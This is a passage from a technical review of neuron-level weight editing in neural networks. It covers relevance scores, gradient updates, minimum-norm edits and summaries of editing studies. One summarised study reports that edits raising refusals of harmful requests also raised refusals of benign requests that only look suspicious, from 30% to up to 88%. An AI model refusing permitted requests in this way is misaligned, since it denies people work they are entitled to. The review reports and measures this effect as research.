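| x3 to h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

h1 has higher relevance than h2, but on A, equal changes to their weights to g have equal effects, which is why raising either by 0.5 took g to 4. The mismatch is larger for the connection from x1 to h2, which has no relevance because its weight is zero. Changing that weight affects g three times as much as changing the weight of either working connection into h2. Setting it to 2/3 would raise h2 from 2 to 4 and g from 3 to 4. An editor might not want to add a connection to the network, but cannot find this option from relevance.

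If a connection passes relevance under the basic rule, then a and δ are both nonzero, so a small change to the weight will change the output. A connection without relevance may be just as useful, or it may be useless because a is zero. A search limited to high-relevance connections therefore finds weights that can change the output, but it can miss better ones.

Something similar happens when choosing between neurons. On B, h1 is off, so its relevance to output 1 is zero, but turning it on with an activation of 1 would raise g by 1. Activation times gradient therefore suits turning a neuron down, since a ReLU neuron that is already off cannot go lower. For turning a neuron up, the gradient alone is a better guide, because it also picks out neurons that are off on the edit input.

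### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

The best-known evidence on this question comes from language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model stores a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

To locate a fact they used causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as "Paris", so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back:

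tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

Next they edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one edit in one chosen layer so that the model gives a false answer. They repeated this in nine layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer towards 1.

Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. The tracing effect measures how far restoring a layer's activations brought back the answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, its correlation with edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

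The average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation within each layer for tracing to explain and weakens the result somewhat. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and with other models and measures of success. They also changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by training the model to give the correct answer from a noised input. Tracing then had some relation to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

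The experiment is only indirect evidence about the relevance procedure, because it located layers rather than neurons and its edits were meant to change the model's answers rather than a neuron's activation. The likely explanation still applies, since tracing finds where information about the answer passes through the model, while an edit can add new information anywhere that later layers will use it.

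Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the problem was with methods that measure only effects on the output. They agreed that choosing components this way often worked no better than updating the whole model. They instead looked for the layers that retrieve a fact, not the later ones that turn it into an answer. For facts about athletes, they trained small classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the model's activations, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. For other facts, they used path patching, which disturbs only the route from one component to another. They first found the components that affected the answer directly, then the layers that affected it through those components.

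Guo and colleagues then used gradient descent to change the facts in three language models, updating only the chosen components. The main selection methods chose the same number of weights. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the model faced multiple-choice questions and when the researchers retrained it on half of the original facts to check whether the other half returned. This supports choosing a neuron for its role inside the network as well as for its effect on the output. However, the training loss was based on the model's answers and set no target for any neuron's activation.

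Later work found that locating a fact is a better guide to where edits will work in some models than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Gradient-based attribution and causal tracing agreed closely on the important layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Tracing also predicted where edits worked in LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, where edits succeeded across a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. Agreement between two ways of locating a fact is therefore weak evidence of where an edit will work.

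The location can also depend on the wording of the fact. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, causal tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. One example is not a systematic test, but it is a reason to compute relevance on several wordings before choosing a neuron.

### Choosing a path by its weight gradients

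Zhai, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Aware Contrastive Knowledge Editing*, responded to Hase and colleagues by choosing a path through all the layers instead of a single layer. In each layer, a path includes one set of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights from the MLP block. The two sets need not belong to the same neuron, so the path is not always a route that a signal follows. Its score is the sum of the gradients of the editing loss with respect to all its weights:

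φ(path) ≈ Σ ∂L/∂θ

This score differs from a path's relevance. In the example, with g in place of the loss, the path from x1 through h1 scores 3 + 2 = 5 and passes a relevance of 3. The path from x2 through h1 scores 1 + 2 = 3 but passes −1, while the path from x2 through h2 scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and passes 0.5. The weights on the path from x2 through h1, which lowers g, are therefore easier to use for raising g than those on the path from x2 through h2, which already raises it. However, gradients with opposite signs can cancel in the sum, even when both weights are sensitive.

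Zhai and colleagues updated the highest-scoring paths. They also used the lowest-scoring path as a contrast, adding a loss term that favors the old answer when the update is applied to that path. They tested the method on batches of 100 edits in GPT-J and compared it with AlphaEdit, another editing method.

| Question set | Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
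| ZsRE | Critical paths | 100 | 63.75 | 93.22 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 99.79 | 96.00 | 28.29 |
| CounterFact | Critical paths | 100 | 12.00 | 17.00 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |

Higher is better in every column. Editing the chosen paths preserved unrelated answers very well on ZsRE but very poorly on CounterFact, where the edits also rarely carried over to reworded questions. The pattern was the same for Llama 3. Editing weights chosen by gradient can therefore produce the wanted answer nearly every time. The scores don't show that the chosen paths are better places to edit than others, because the methods compared differ in how they update weights as well as in how they choose them.

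### Where training changed the weights

A neuron can be important because it passes on a signal that earlier weights created. Suppose further training raised the weight from x1 to h1 from 0.5 to 1 and left all the other weights unchanged. Before that training, h1 would have been 0.5 on A, and g would have been 1.5. Copying the trained activation of g into the old network restores the full output of 3, which makes g look responsible for the change. Copying g's trained incoming weights has no effect, because training didn't change them. Copying h1's trained incoming weights restores the full output.

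In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base language models with versions trained to follow instructions, on tasks such as writing only in capital letters. For each task, they found a direction in the model's activations associated with the instruction. They then copied weights from the trained version into the base model, one component at a time, and measured how much each copy reduced the difference between the two models along that direction.

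In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations singled out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights singled out neurons in earlier layers. The two lists overlapped little. On the capital-letters task, removing a few of the top attention heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced back from the 20 top heads to find the neurons supplying them. On average across six tasks, copying weights had also identified about 35% of these neurons.

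They also tested which of a neuron's weights mattered for finding it. Copying only the incoming weights reproduced much of the ranking obtained from all its weights, while copying only the outgoing weights reproduced much less of it. This suits a procedure that edits a neuron's incoming weights. But the finding is about instruction training, and someone editing a single trained model has no earlier version to compare it with.

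Testing every neuron was slow, so Sun and colleagues also used an approximation, which multiplies the training change in each weight, Δw, by the gradient with respect to that weight:

score ≈ Σ Δw · ∂F/∂w

Here F measures how well the activations match the instruction direction. Relevance multiplies the same kind of gradient by the present weight instead of the change that training made. An edit's effect depends on a future change to the weight, which neither score includes. The approximation took about 6 seconds on the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 25 hours for the full test, and found 80% of the full test's top 1,000 neurons. On a 13-billion-weight model it took 28 seconds instead of 20 days but found only 49%. It can narrow down the candidates, which the editor then needs to test directly.

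### Testing how well each score selects neurons

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of selecting rows of weights in language models. A row contains all the weights that produce one number in a layer's output, so setting the row to zero makes that number zero. The researchers removed the rows each method ranked either least or most important, without retraining, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 30% of the rows removed.

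| Method | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the least important rows | Perplexity without the most important rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |

Integrated gradients and LRP were far better than Wanda and mean activation at finding rows that the model could do without. Wanda combines weight size with the typical size of the arriving activation, and mean activation uses only the size of the row's output. Neither accounts for how later layers use that output, which the backward calculation does. The first column gives the rank correlation between rankings from different texts. A repeatable ranking isn't necessarily right, since Wanda's was almost perfectly repeatable but did the most damage.

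This strongly supports relevance as a measure of the effect of removal, which is how Mozer and Smolensky defined it. It does not test whether relevance finds the best weights to adjust, because setting a whole row to zero removes what its present weights contribute, whereas a gradient edit can also use weights that currently contribute little.

In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues tried to make models refuse more harmful requests. They scored each row by how much it favoured complying over refusing, and looked for rows that did this more on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones. They lowered the scores of rows that mattered for ordinary text, then set the highest-scoring rows to zero. When relevance methods chose the rows, the edited Llama 3.1 8B refused 82–95% of requests involving hate or crime and at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Before the edit, it refused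 49% of the hate requests, the highest rate for any category.

To check whether the choice of rows mattered, they also removed the same number of random rows from each layer. For crime, removing the rows chosen by LRP gave a refusal rate of 93%, compared with an average of 26% for random rows. For medical requests, the rates were 77% and 0.3%. Relevance had therefore helped find the right rows within layers, not just the right layers. However, the edits also raised refusals on a separate set of harmless requests that look suspicious, from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

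LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusals, but through largely different rows. Of the rows in the top 1% of either list, only 3–6% were in both. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, and the methods were even on the two larger ones. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many sets of rows are sufficient, but do not claim that any one set is necessary. An editor therefore does not need to find a unique location, but should compare several candidate sets of rows on the model in question.

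For the same reason, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited location stores the behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit to a language model's activations at a given location, and found that such edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model towards the wanted behaviour.

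Comparing two relevance methods also doesn't show whether they found the right weights, because they can agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) is a test bed that fixes which weights will store a piece of knowledge before the model sees the data, so researchers can check a method's choice of weights against a known location.

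## The gradient step on upstream weights

After choosing a target neuron and a set of upstream weights, the editor has to decide how far to move each weight. The gradient gives a direction and a prediction of the effect. The prediction is exact when only one layer changes and no neuron switches on or off, and approximate otherwise.

### The gradient for each weight

Write the target neuron's pre-activation as z = Σ wᵢ·aᵢ + b and its activation as y = φ(z), where aᵢ is the number arriving on connection i and φ is the neuron's fixed function. If wᵢ grows slightly, z grows aᵢ times as much, and y grows by that amount times the slope of φ at z. Therefore

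∂y/∂wᵢ = φ′(z) · aᵢ

The bias acts as a weight on a constant input of 1, so its rate is φ′(z). For ReLU, this slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. On A, g is on and receives 2 from each hidden neuron, so both of its incoming weights have a rate of 2.

A weight further back affects y through the neuron it leads to. Let v be the weight from input xⱼ to hidden neuron i, which has pre-activation zᵢ and feeds the target through wᵢ. The chain rule multiplies the rates along the way:

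∂y/∂v = φ′(z) · wᵢ · φ′(zᵢ) · xⱼ

For the weight from x1 to h1 on A, this is 1·1·1·3 = 3. The formula also gives the values stated earlier for the other first-layer weights.

In a deeper network a hidden neuron can reach the target by several routes, and the rates for the routes add up. A program handles this by passing one number δ backwards to each neuron. It starts with δ = φ′(z) at the target, and for every earlier neuron i it computes

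δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) · Σₖ wᵢₖ·δₖ

where the sum runs over the neurons k that i feeds. The gradient for any weight is then the activation arriving on it times the δ of the neuron it leads to. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many weights there are. The backward pass starts at the target neuron instead of the network's output, so weights that come after the target get no gradient.

Many recent language models have neurons that compute y = SiLU(z)·u, where z and u are weighted sums with separate sets of incoming weights. A weight leading into z has a rate of SiLU′(z)·u·aᵢ, and a weight leading into u has a rate of SiLU(z)·aᵢ. If u is negative and z is positive, lowering z raises y, so a larger weighted sum doesn't always mean a larger activation.

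### Pushing the activation or aiming for a value

One objective is simply the activation itself. To raise it, the editor repeats the step

w ← w + η · ∂y/∂w

where η is the step size, and to lower it the editor subtracts instead. Nothing in this objective tells the program when to stop. If only g's two incoming weights change and η is 0.05, every step adds 0.05·(2² + 2²) = 0.4 to g on A, which goes to 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 and so on without end. If all the upstream weights change, the growth speeds up. With a step size of 1/21.75, g goes from 3 to 4.07, then 5.47, then 7.30, because each step increases both the hidden activations and the weights that multiply them.

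The other objective is to bring the activation to a set value t by lowering the loss ½(y − t)². Its gradient is the gradient of y multiplied by (y − t), so the steps point the same way as before but shrink as the activation approaches t. With t = 4 and η = 0.05, g rises to 3.4, 3.64 and 3.78 over three steps. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 8η, as long as g stays active. A step size of 1/8 reaches 4 in one step, and a step size above 1/4 makes the error grow.

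A target value suits an edit better because the editor can define in advance when the edit is finished. The editor must choose a sensible target, for instance from the activations the neuron already reaches on other inputs. Raising or lowering the activation without a target is more natural when the activation is only one part of a larger training objective whose other terms limit the change.

Le (2026), in *YFPO*, trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, in this second way. Le used an LRP method to find 1,024 coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs with high relevance to mathematical answers. Each coordinate mixes the activations of many neurons. Le then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, rewarding higher activations on the better answer. The reward has no target value, but it standardises the scores within each batch, so scaling up all the activations by the same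 factor does not increase the reward.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 37.00% over three saved versions of the model with the strongest reward, compared with 36.49% without the reward and 36.54% before this training. The gain over the model without the reward is about seven of the 1,319 test questions, which could easily be chance. Le also did not try rewarding randomly chosen coordinates, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing them by relevance helped.

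### The smallest change in one layer

Many weight changes produce the same activation, and the minimum-norm update is the one with the smallest sum of squares. To derive it for a single neuron, let a be the list of arriving activations and c the wanted change in pre-activation. The weight change Δw has to satisfy

Σ Δwᵢ · aᵢ = c

Any Δw consists of a multiple of a plus a remainder at right angles to a. The remainder contributes nothing to this sum, but it does add to the sum of squares, so the smallest solution leaves it out. The right multiple of a is

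Δw = c · a / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared activations. The sum of squares of the change itself is c²/‖a‖², so a neuron with strong inputs needs a smaller edit than one with weak inputs.

For g on A, c is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2² + 2² = 8. Each weight therefore changes by 2/8 = 0.25, from (1, 0.5) to (1.25, 0.75), and g becomes 1.25·2 + 0.75·2 = 4. Repeated gradient steps on these two weights end at the same weights, because every step is a multiple of the same list a.

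Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a general version of this result for a whole layer. Their theorem gives the smallest change to one weight matrix that produces a specified network output. Let R hold the activations arriving at the layer, with one column for each input, and let Z hold the layer's present pre-activations. The first task is to work backwards from the wanted output to the pre-activations Z* that would produce it. The smallest change is then

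ΔW = (Z* − Z) · R†

where R† is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for division that also works when R has no ordinary inverse. For a single input with arriving activations a, R† is just a divided by ‖a‖², written as a row. If no change can achieve the wanted pre-activations on several inputs at once, the formula gives the closest fit.

The theorem assumes that the layers after the edited one are locally invertible, meaning that near the current values one can find pre-activations that produce the desired output. This condition is demanding when the desired output lies many layers later, but mild when the goal is to change a neuron in the edited layer itself, because one then only needs to find the pre-activation that gives the desired activation. For a ReLU neuron, a positive activation equals its pre-activation. If the other neurons in the layer are to stay the same on the edit input,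 their rows in ΔW are zero, so the edit is rank-one and its only nonzero row is the single-neuron update derived above.

Evans and Tanner compared the formula with training on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For each layer, they calculated the smallest change that would produce a set of scores in which the second-placed class narrowly won. They then trained that layer alone to flip the class, with a penalty on large changes. No successful flip was smaller than the calculated change. With a suitable penalty, training came close to it in the last two layers, at 0.110 against 0.104 and 0.112 against 0.105. (These are square roots of the sums of squares.)

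With a weak penalty, the change to the second layer was 0.654, compared with a calculated 0.198, and the new class won by a margin of about 15. The classification loss has no target value, so it kept pushing the scores apart long after the class had flipped. The theorem covers one exact set of scores, and other sets would also have flipped the class, so the agreement in the earlier layers is partly an empirical finding.

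### Changing several layers at once

Evans and Tanner also show that allowing more layers to change can never make the smallest total change larger, since the extra layers could always stay as they are. They found no closed formula for several layers, so an editor has to rely on gradient steps. The usual way to choose the first step size is to divide the wanted change by the sum of the squared rates. For the eight upstream weights of g on A this sum is

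2² + 2² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 21.75

A step of size 1/21.75 changes each weight by its rate divided by 21.75. Based on the gradient, g should rise by exactly 1. The calculation on A is as follows.

1. The weights into h1 change by 0.138, 0.046 and 0.046, which raises h1 from 2 to 2.506.
2. The weights into h2 change by 0.069, 0.023 and 0.023, which raises h2 from 2 to 2.253.
3. The weights into g each rise by 0.092, to 1.092 and 0.592.
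4. The new value of g is 1.092·2.506 + 0.592·2.253 = 4.07.

The extra 0.07 appears because changes in successive layers multiply. The gradient includes the separate effects of increasing the hidden activations and increasing the weights into g, but not the product of the two increases, which adds 0.092·(0.506 + 0.253) = 0.07. Recomputing the gradient and taking a second, much smaller step brings g to 4.0003.

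Updating only the first layer causes no such error as long as the neurons stay on. The squared rates then sum to 13.75, and a step of size 1/13.75 raises h1 to 2.8 and h2 to 2.4, so g is exactly 2.8 + 0.5·2.4 = 4.

An editor guided by relevance would make a narrower edit, changing only the weight from h1 to g, because the relevance region x1 reaches g through h1. That weight has to rise by 0.5. The table compares the three edits on A.

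| Weights changed | Size of each change | g on A | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights into g | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Weight from h1 to g | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| All eight upstream weights, one step | 0.02 to 0.14 | 4.07 | 0.046 |

The relevance-guided edit is the largest of the three. This follows from the formula, because restricting which weights may change can only increase the smallest possible change. An editor would accept the larger change to control which inputs it affects, and the three edits do affect B, C and k differently.

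If the weight from x1 to h1 can also change, the edit runs along the whole path from the relevance region. The rates are 3 and 2, so the step size is 1/13. This edit is much smaller, with a sum of squares of 0.077, but one step takes g to 4.11. The error is larger than with all eight weights because the change is split between only two weights, so each one moves further.

In a large model, the gradient can also indicate which layers need the smallest changes. For the language model Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact backward calculation with a gradient approximation, and estimated that shifting the output would take smaller changes in later layers than in earlier ones. They treat this as a sensitivity analysis, not a guarantee, because it assumes the pattern of active neurons hardly changes.

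In a ReLU network, that assumption limits the size of a step. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) explain in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that such a network computes a single linear formula within each region of its input space. They prove for networks without biases that, at almost all settings of the weights, a small enough change to the weights leaves the same set of on-off patterns available. A larger change can carry the edit input across a boundary between regions. Suppose the editor wants to lower g on A from 3 to 0.2 by changing only the first layer. The gradient step that should do this takes h1's pre-activation to −0.24, which ReLU sets to zero. With h2 at 0.88, g ends up at 0.44 instead of 0.2.

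### Neurons that are off

On B, h1 is off, with a pre-activation of −1. The slope of ReLU there is zero, so every weight leading to h1 has a gradient of zero and won't change at any step size. This also limits how a gradient step can raise g, further on. On B, the step can change only the weights into h2 and the weight from h2 to g. The weight from h1 to g has a gradient of zero because h1 outputs zero.

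The remedy for a target neuron that is off is to take the gradient of its pre-activation, which leaves out the slope:

∂z/∂wᵢ = aᵢ

For h1 to have an activation of 1 on B, its pre-activation must rise by 2, from −1 to 1. The squared entries of B = (0, 1, 3) sum to 10, so the minimum-norm update is 2·(0, 1, 3)/10 = (0, 0.2, 0.6). The weights into h1 become 1, −0.8 and 0.6, which give −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 on B. An editor who applies this update gradually and watches only the activation will see no change during the first half, while the pre-activation rises from −1 to 0.

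The same remedy doesn't work automatically for inactive neurons between the input and the target. The editor has to choose which ones to turn on and then treat each of those as a target too.

Smooth functions such as SiLU avoid the zero slope, but their slope can be negative. This happens with SiLU at z = −2, where a gradient step to raise the activation lowers z further. The activation then rises towards zero but can never become positive. To reach an activation of 1, the editor again has to raise the pre-activation directly, to about 1.28.

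A ReLU neuron's activation cannot fall below zero. To bring g on A down to zero, c is −3 and each incoming weight falls by 0.75, which makes the pre-activation exactly zero. This is the smallest edit that switches g off, but a slightly different input could switch it back on. Setting the pre-activation target to −1 leaves a margin. Each weight then falls by 1, to 0 and −0.5, and g stays at zero for inputs close to A.

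A step that is too large can also switch the neuron off. Suppose the editor wants to lower g on A from 3 to 1, using the squared loss, a step size of 0.25 and only g's incoming weights. The step lowers the pre-activation by 4, to −1. Both the activation and the slope are now 0, so later steps cannot correct the overshoot.

### Shared weights, normalisation and zero weights

A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position of the image, so an edit computed for one position also applies at all the others. For example, a filter with weights (1, −1) sliding along the input (3, 1, 0) gives 3 − 1 = 2 at the first position and 1 − 0 = 1 at the second. The minimum-norm update that raises the first value to 3 is (3, 1)/10 = (0.3, 0.1), which makes the filter (1.3, −0.9). This update also raises the second value, from 1 to 1.3.

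Evans and Tanner extend their theorem to such layers by writing the input patch at each position as a separate column of R, which lets the editor specify what should happen at every position. Keeping the second value at 1 while raising the first to 3 requires a change of (0, 1), whose sum of squares is ten times as large. The same issue arises in language models, with tokens in place of positions. If the objective is an average over positions or tokens, its gradient is the average of their individual gradients, and positions or tokens where the neuron is off contribute nothing.

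Batch normalisation in a trained image classifier only multiplies the gradients by a constant, so Evans and Tanner's result still applies. The editor has to run the network in evaluation mode, because in training mode the layer recomputes its scaling from each batch of inputs. Doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights would then leave its normalised value almost unchanged.

In most language models, by contrast, the normalising factor depends on the activations themselves. Suppose the example network divided h1 and h2 by their root mean square before passing them to g. On A, the pair (2, 2) would become (1, 1), and g would be 1.5. Raising h1 alone from 2 to 4 would raise g only to 1.58, and no change to the first layer could raise it further, because the normalised pair always has the same size. The weights into g apply after the normalisation, so changing them can raise g past this limit.

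The gradient of g with respect to h1 would be 0.125, compared with 0.5 if the dividing factor were constant. RelP treats that factor as constant, so an editor who uses RelP to find the neuron has to return to the ordinary gradient to change its output.

Gradient steps also change weights that are currently zero. The step on all eight upstream weights creates a connection of 0.046 from x3 to h1 and one of 0.069 from x1 to h2. An editor who wants to avoid adding connections has to mask these weights, setting their changes to zero at every step. Masking makes little difference on A, where the remaining six squared rates add up to 18.5 and a step of size 1/18.5 takes g to 4.06. It matters much more on B. If the weight from x3 to h1 has to stay at zero, the whole increase of 2 must come from the weight from x2, which goes from −1 to 1, so x2 excites h1 instead of inhibiting it.

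### Adam and other optimisers

People rarely train networks with plain gradient steps. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, the gradient's size cancels out, leaving only its sign, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost the same amount.

When editing all eight upstream weights on A, the rates are all positive and add up to 11.5, so Adam would need to move each weight by 1/11.5 = 0.087. The weight from x2 to h2, with a rate of 0.5, would move as far as the weight from x1 to h1, with a rate of 3. This step takes g to 4.08, close to the result of the plain step, but the sum of squared changes is 0.060 instead of 0.046. The difference grows when many weights have tiny gradients, because Adam moves them as much as the weights with large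 gradients.

Adam's running averages carry over from one step to the next, so the weights can keep moving after the neuron has reached its target. Some versions of Adam add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even those with no gradient. Masking the gradient doesn't stop this, so the mask has to apply to the final weight update. For a small edit, it is simpler to take plain gradient steps and recompute the neuron's activation after each one.

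### Layer-wise feedback propagation

So far relevance has chosen the weights and the gradient has changed them. Weber, Berend and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training Through Layer-Wise Feedback Propagation*, use the rules of LRP for the change itself. Their method, LFP, gives each output a reward, which is positive if the output was helpful and negative if it was harmful. It passes the reward backwards in the same proportions as LRP passes relevance, so each neuron j receives a reward rⱼ. The weight from unit i to neuron j then changes by η times

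dᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · aᵢ · rⱼ / zⱼ

Apart from the sign of the weight, this is the share of the reward that passes along the connection. Connections that contributed to a rewarded result grow stronger, and those that worked against it grow weaker.

Weber and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, LFP is the same as gradient descent with each weight's step multiplied by the size of that weight, if the reward is the output times the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises. This is easy to check on A. To raise g, the reward is 3·1 = 3, which divides among the earlier units as the relevance did. The last column of the table gives the resulting changes before multiplying by η.

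| Connection | Weight | Gradient | LFP change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to g | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 to g | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 to h1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 to h2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 to h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each LFP change is the same size as the relevance passed along its connection. LFP therefore leaves absent connections at zero without a mask, but it also cannot use the weight from x1 to h2, which has the fourth-largest gradient. A step size of 1/16.5 gives a predicted increase in g of 1, and the actual result is 4.08. LFP does not help with inactive neurons either, since a neuron that contributed nothing receives no reward.

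The equivalence fails for functions other than ReLU and its close relatives. If g used the hyperbolic tangent, its output on A would already be close to its maximum, and the gradients would be tiny. LFP ignores the slope, so with the same step size it would change the weight from h1 more than thirty times as much as the gradient rule scaled by weight size, for almost no gain in output. Ignoring the slope helps with units that output only 0 or 1, because their slope is zero wherever it is defined. Weber and colleagues used LFP to train networks of such units, known as spiking networks, which ordinary gradients cannot train directly.

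In practice they use the ε rule, which they note can change the sign of an update. On three simple classification tasks, LFP reached the same accuracy as gradient descent with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller. It also left more weights close to zero, which makes a network easier to prune. An LFP update takes about as much computation as a gradient descent update, one forward and one backward pass.

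These experiments trained whole networks to classify and did not edit single neurons. Weber and colleagues point out that the reward at a neuron could come from any source, so an editor could place one on a target neuron and apply the same rule to the weights upstream of it. They report no test of this.

Weber, Berend and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under the same title, and PyPI's *Gradient-free Neural Network Training based on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)* describes a software package for it. Other researchers have mostly used explanations differently. In *IMPACTX*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier survey's list of four ways to improve a network with explanations: changing its training data, its intermediate features, its loss or its gradient updates. They cite only one example of changing the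 gradient updates, which also used LRP. Their own method changes the features and the loss.

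## Edits to image classifiers

A person can point to the part of a photograph that misled the network. Experiments on image networks come closest to the full procedure, but in most of them that region comes from a person or a cleaned copy of the image instead of a relevance map, and the edit targets the outputs of a whole layer instead of a single neuron.

### Marked regions and rank-one edits

The approach began with networks that generate pictures. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for users to change what such a network draws by marking regions in a few of its pictures. In one example, the user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head in another picture, and marks the heads of a few more horses to show where the change should apply. The program then edits one layer so that the network draws hats on horses in general.

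Bau and colleagues treat that layer as a lookup table. The activations arriving at one position in the image form a key k, which the layer turns into a value v = W·k, where W is its weight matrix. The horse's head supplies the key k*, and the pasted helmet supplies the wanted value v*. The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ·dᵀ

Here d has one number for each incoming connection and Λ has one for each neuron, so every neuron's incoming weights change by a multiple of the same list d. If d is the key and only one neuron has to change, this is the minimum-norm update. Bau and colleagues adjust d using statistics of the keys in other images, to disturb those images less. They find Λ by gradient steps.

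They measured how much the restriction to one direction matters by turning church domes into spires in 10,000 generated pictures. The last column of the table gives the visible change outside the domes, measured by LPIPS, where 0 means no change.

| Weights allowed to change | Dome pixels changed as wanted | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one direction | 92% | 0.02 |
| One layer, any direction | 81% | 0.29 |
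| All weights | 41% | 0.36 |

Confining the edit to one layer reduced the damage only a little, while confining it to one direction reduced it more than tenfold. In another task, which was to add open-mouthed smiles to faces, the edit confined to one direction raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%, compared with 91% when the direction was free. However, it again caused much less change outside the mouth (0.04 against 0.30).

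Another of their tests compares a weight edit with deleting neurons. Some of the generated pictures of churches contained text like a stock-photo watermark. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten pictures and found the 60 neurons whose activity correlated most with the marked regions. Among 1,000 pictures from the original network, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Switching off 30 of the neurons removed the text in the middle but left text at the bottom of 6 pictures. Switching off all 60 still left text in 4 pictures and began to distort the buildings. Bau and colleagues then took one picture in which switching off 30 neurons had worked and used it as the target for a rank-one edit, which removed all the visible text. This is probably because a rank-one edit has a large effect only where the incoming activations resemble the key, whereas deleting a neuron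 removes its output everywhere.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the same update to classifiers. The user supplies an image and a copy with one marked region altered. The edit makes a layer respond to the altered region as it responded to the original, without using any class label. In one experiment, the image showed a police van on a road, and the copy had snow in place of the road. After the edit, the classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same pair did not help. Santurkar and colleagues also checked for side effects on the 246 ordinary test images that contained snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

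They also corrected a well-known fault in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could classify a teapot or another household object as an iPod if a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was stuck to it. An edit computed from a single pair made CLIP treat the word as blank paper and corrected every such error in their test. Fine-tuning the edited layer and all later ones could also correct many of these errors, but it often did harm elsewhere, such as lowering accuracy on pictures of real iPods.

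Deletion can also work well on this fault. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes removing 300 components, or 0.4% of the total, from another version of CLIP. Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on images with computer-added text and from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real labels, and did not fall on images without text. Deletion suits this case because the network only has to ignore the text, but deleting components could not have made a network treat snow as road.

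For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used software to find objects in photographs and give them a new texture, such as wood on the wheels of cars. They edited a classifier with three pairs from one class and tested it on other classes containing the same altered object. Editing often cut errors on those classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected. The side effects were small partly because they chose the layer and other settings using validation images and rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%.

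Santurkar and colleagues got better edits when they matched the layer's outputs across the whole image instead of only in the marked region. They suggest that the unaltered parts of the image act as extra constraints, because the layer has to keep producing the same outputs there.

### Choosing the layer by attribution

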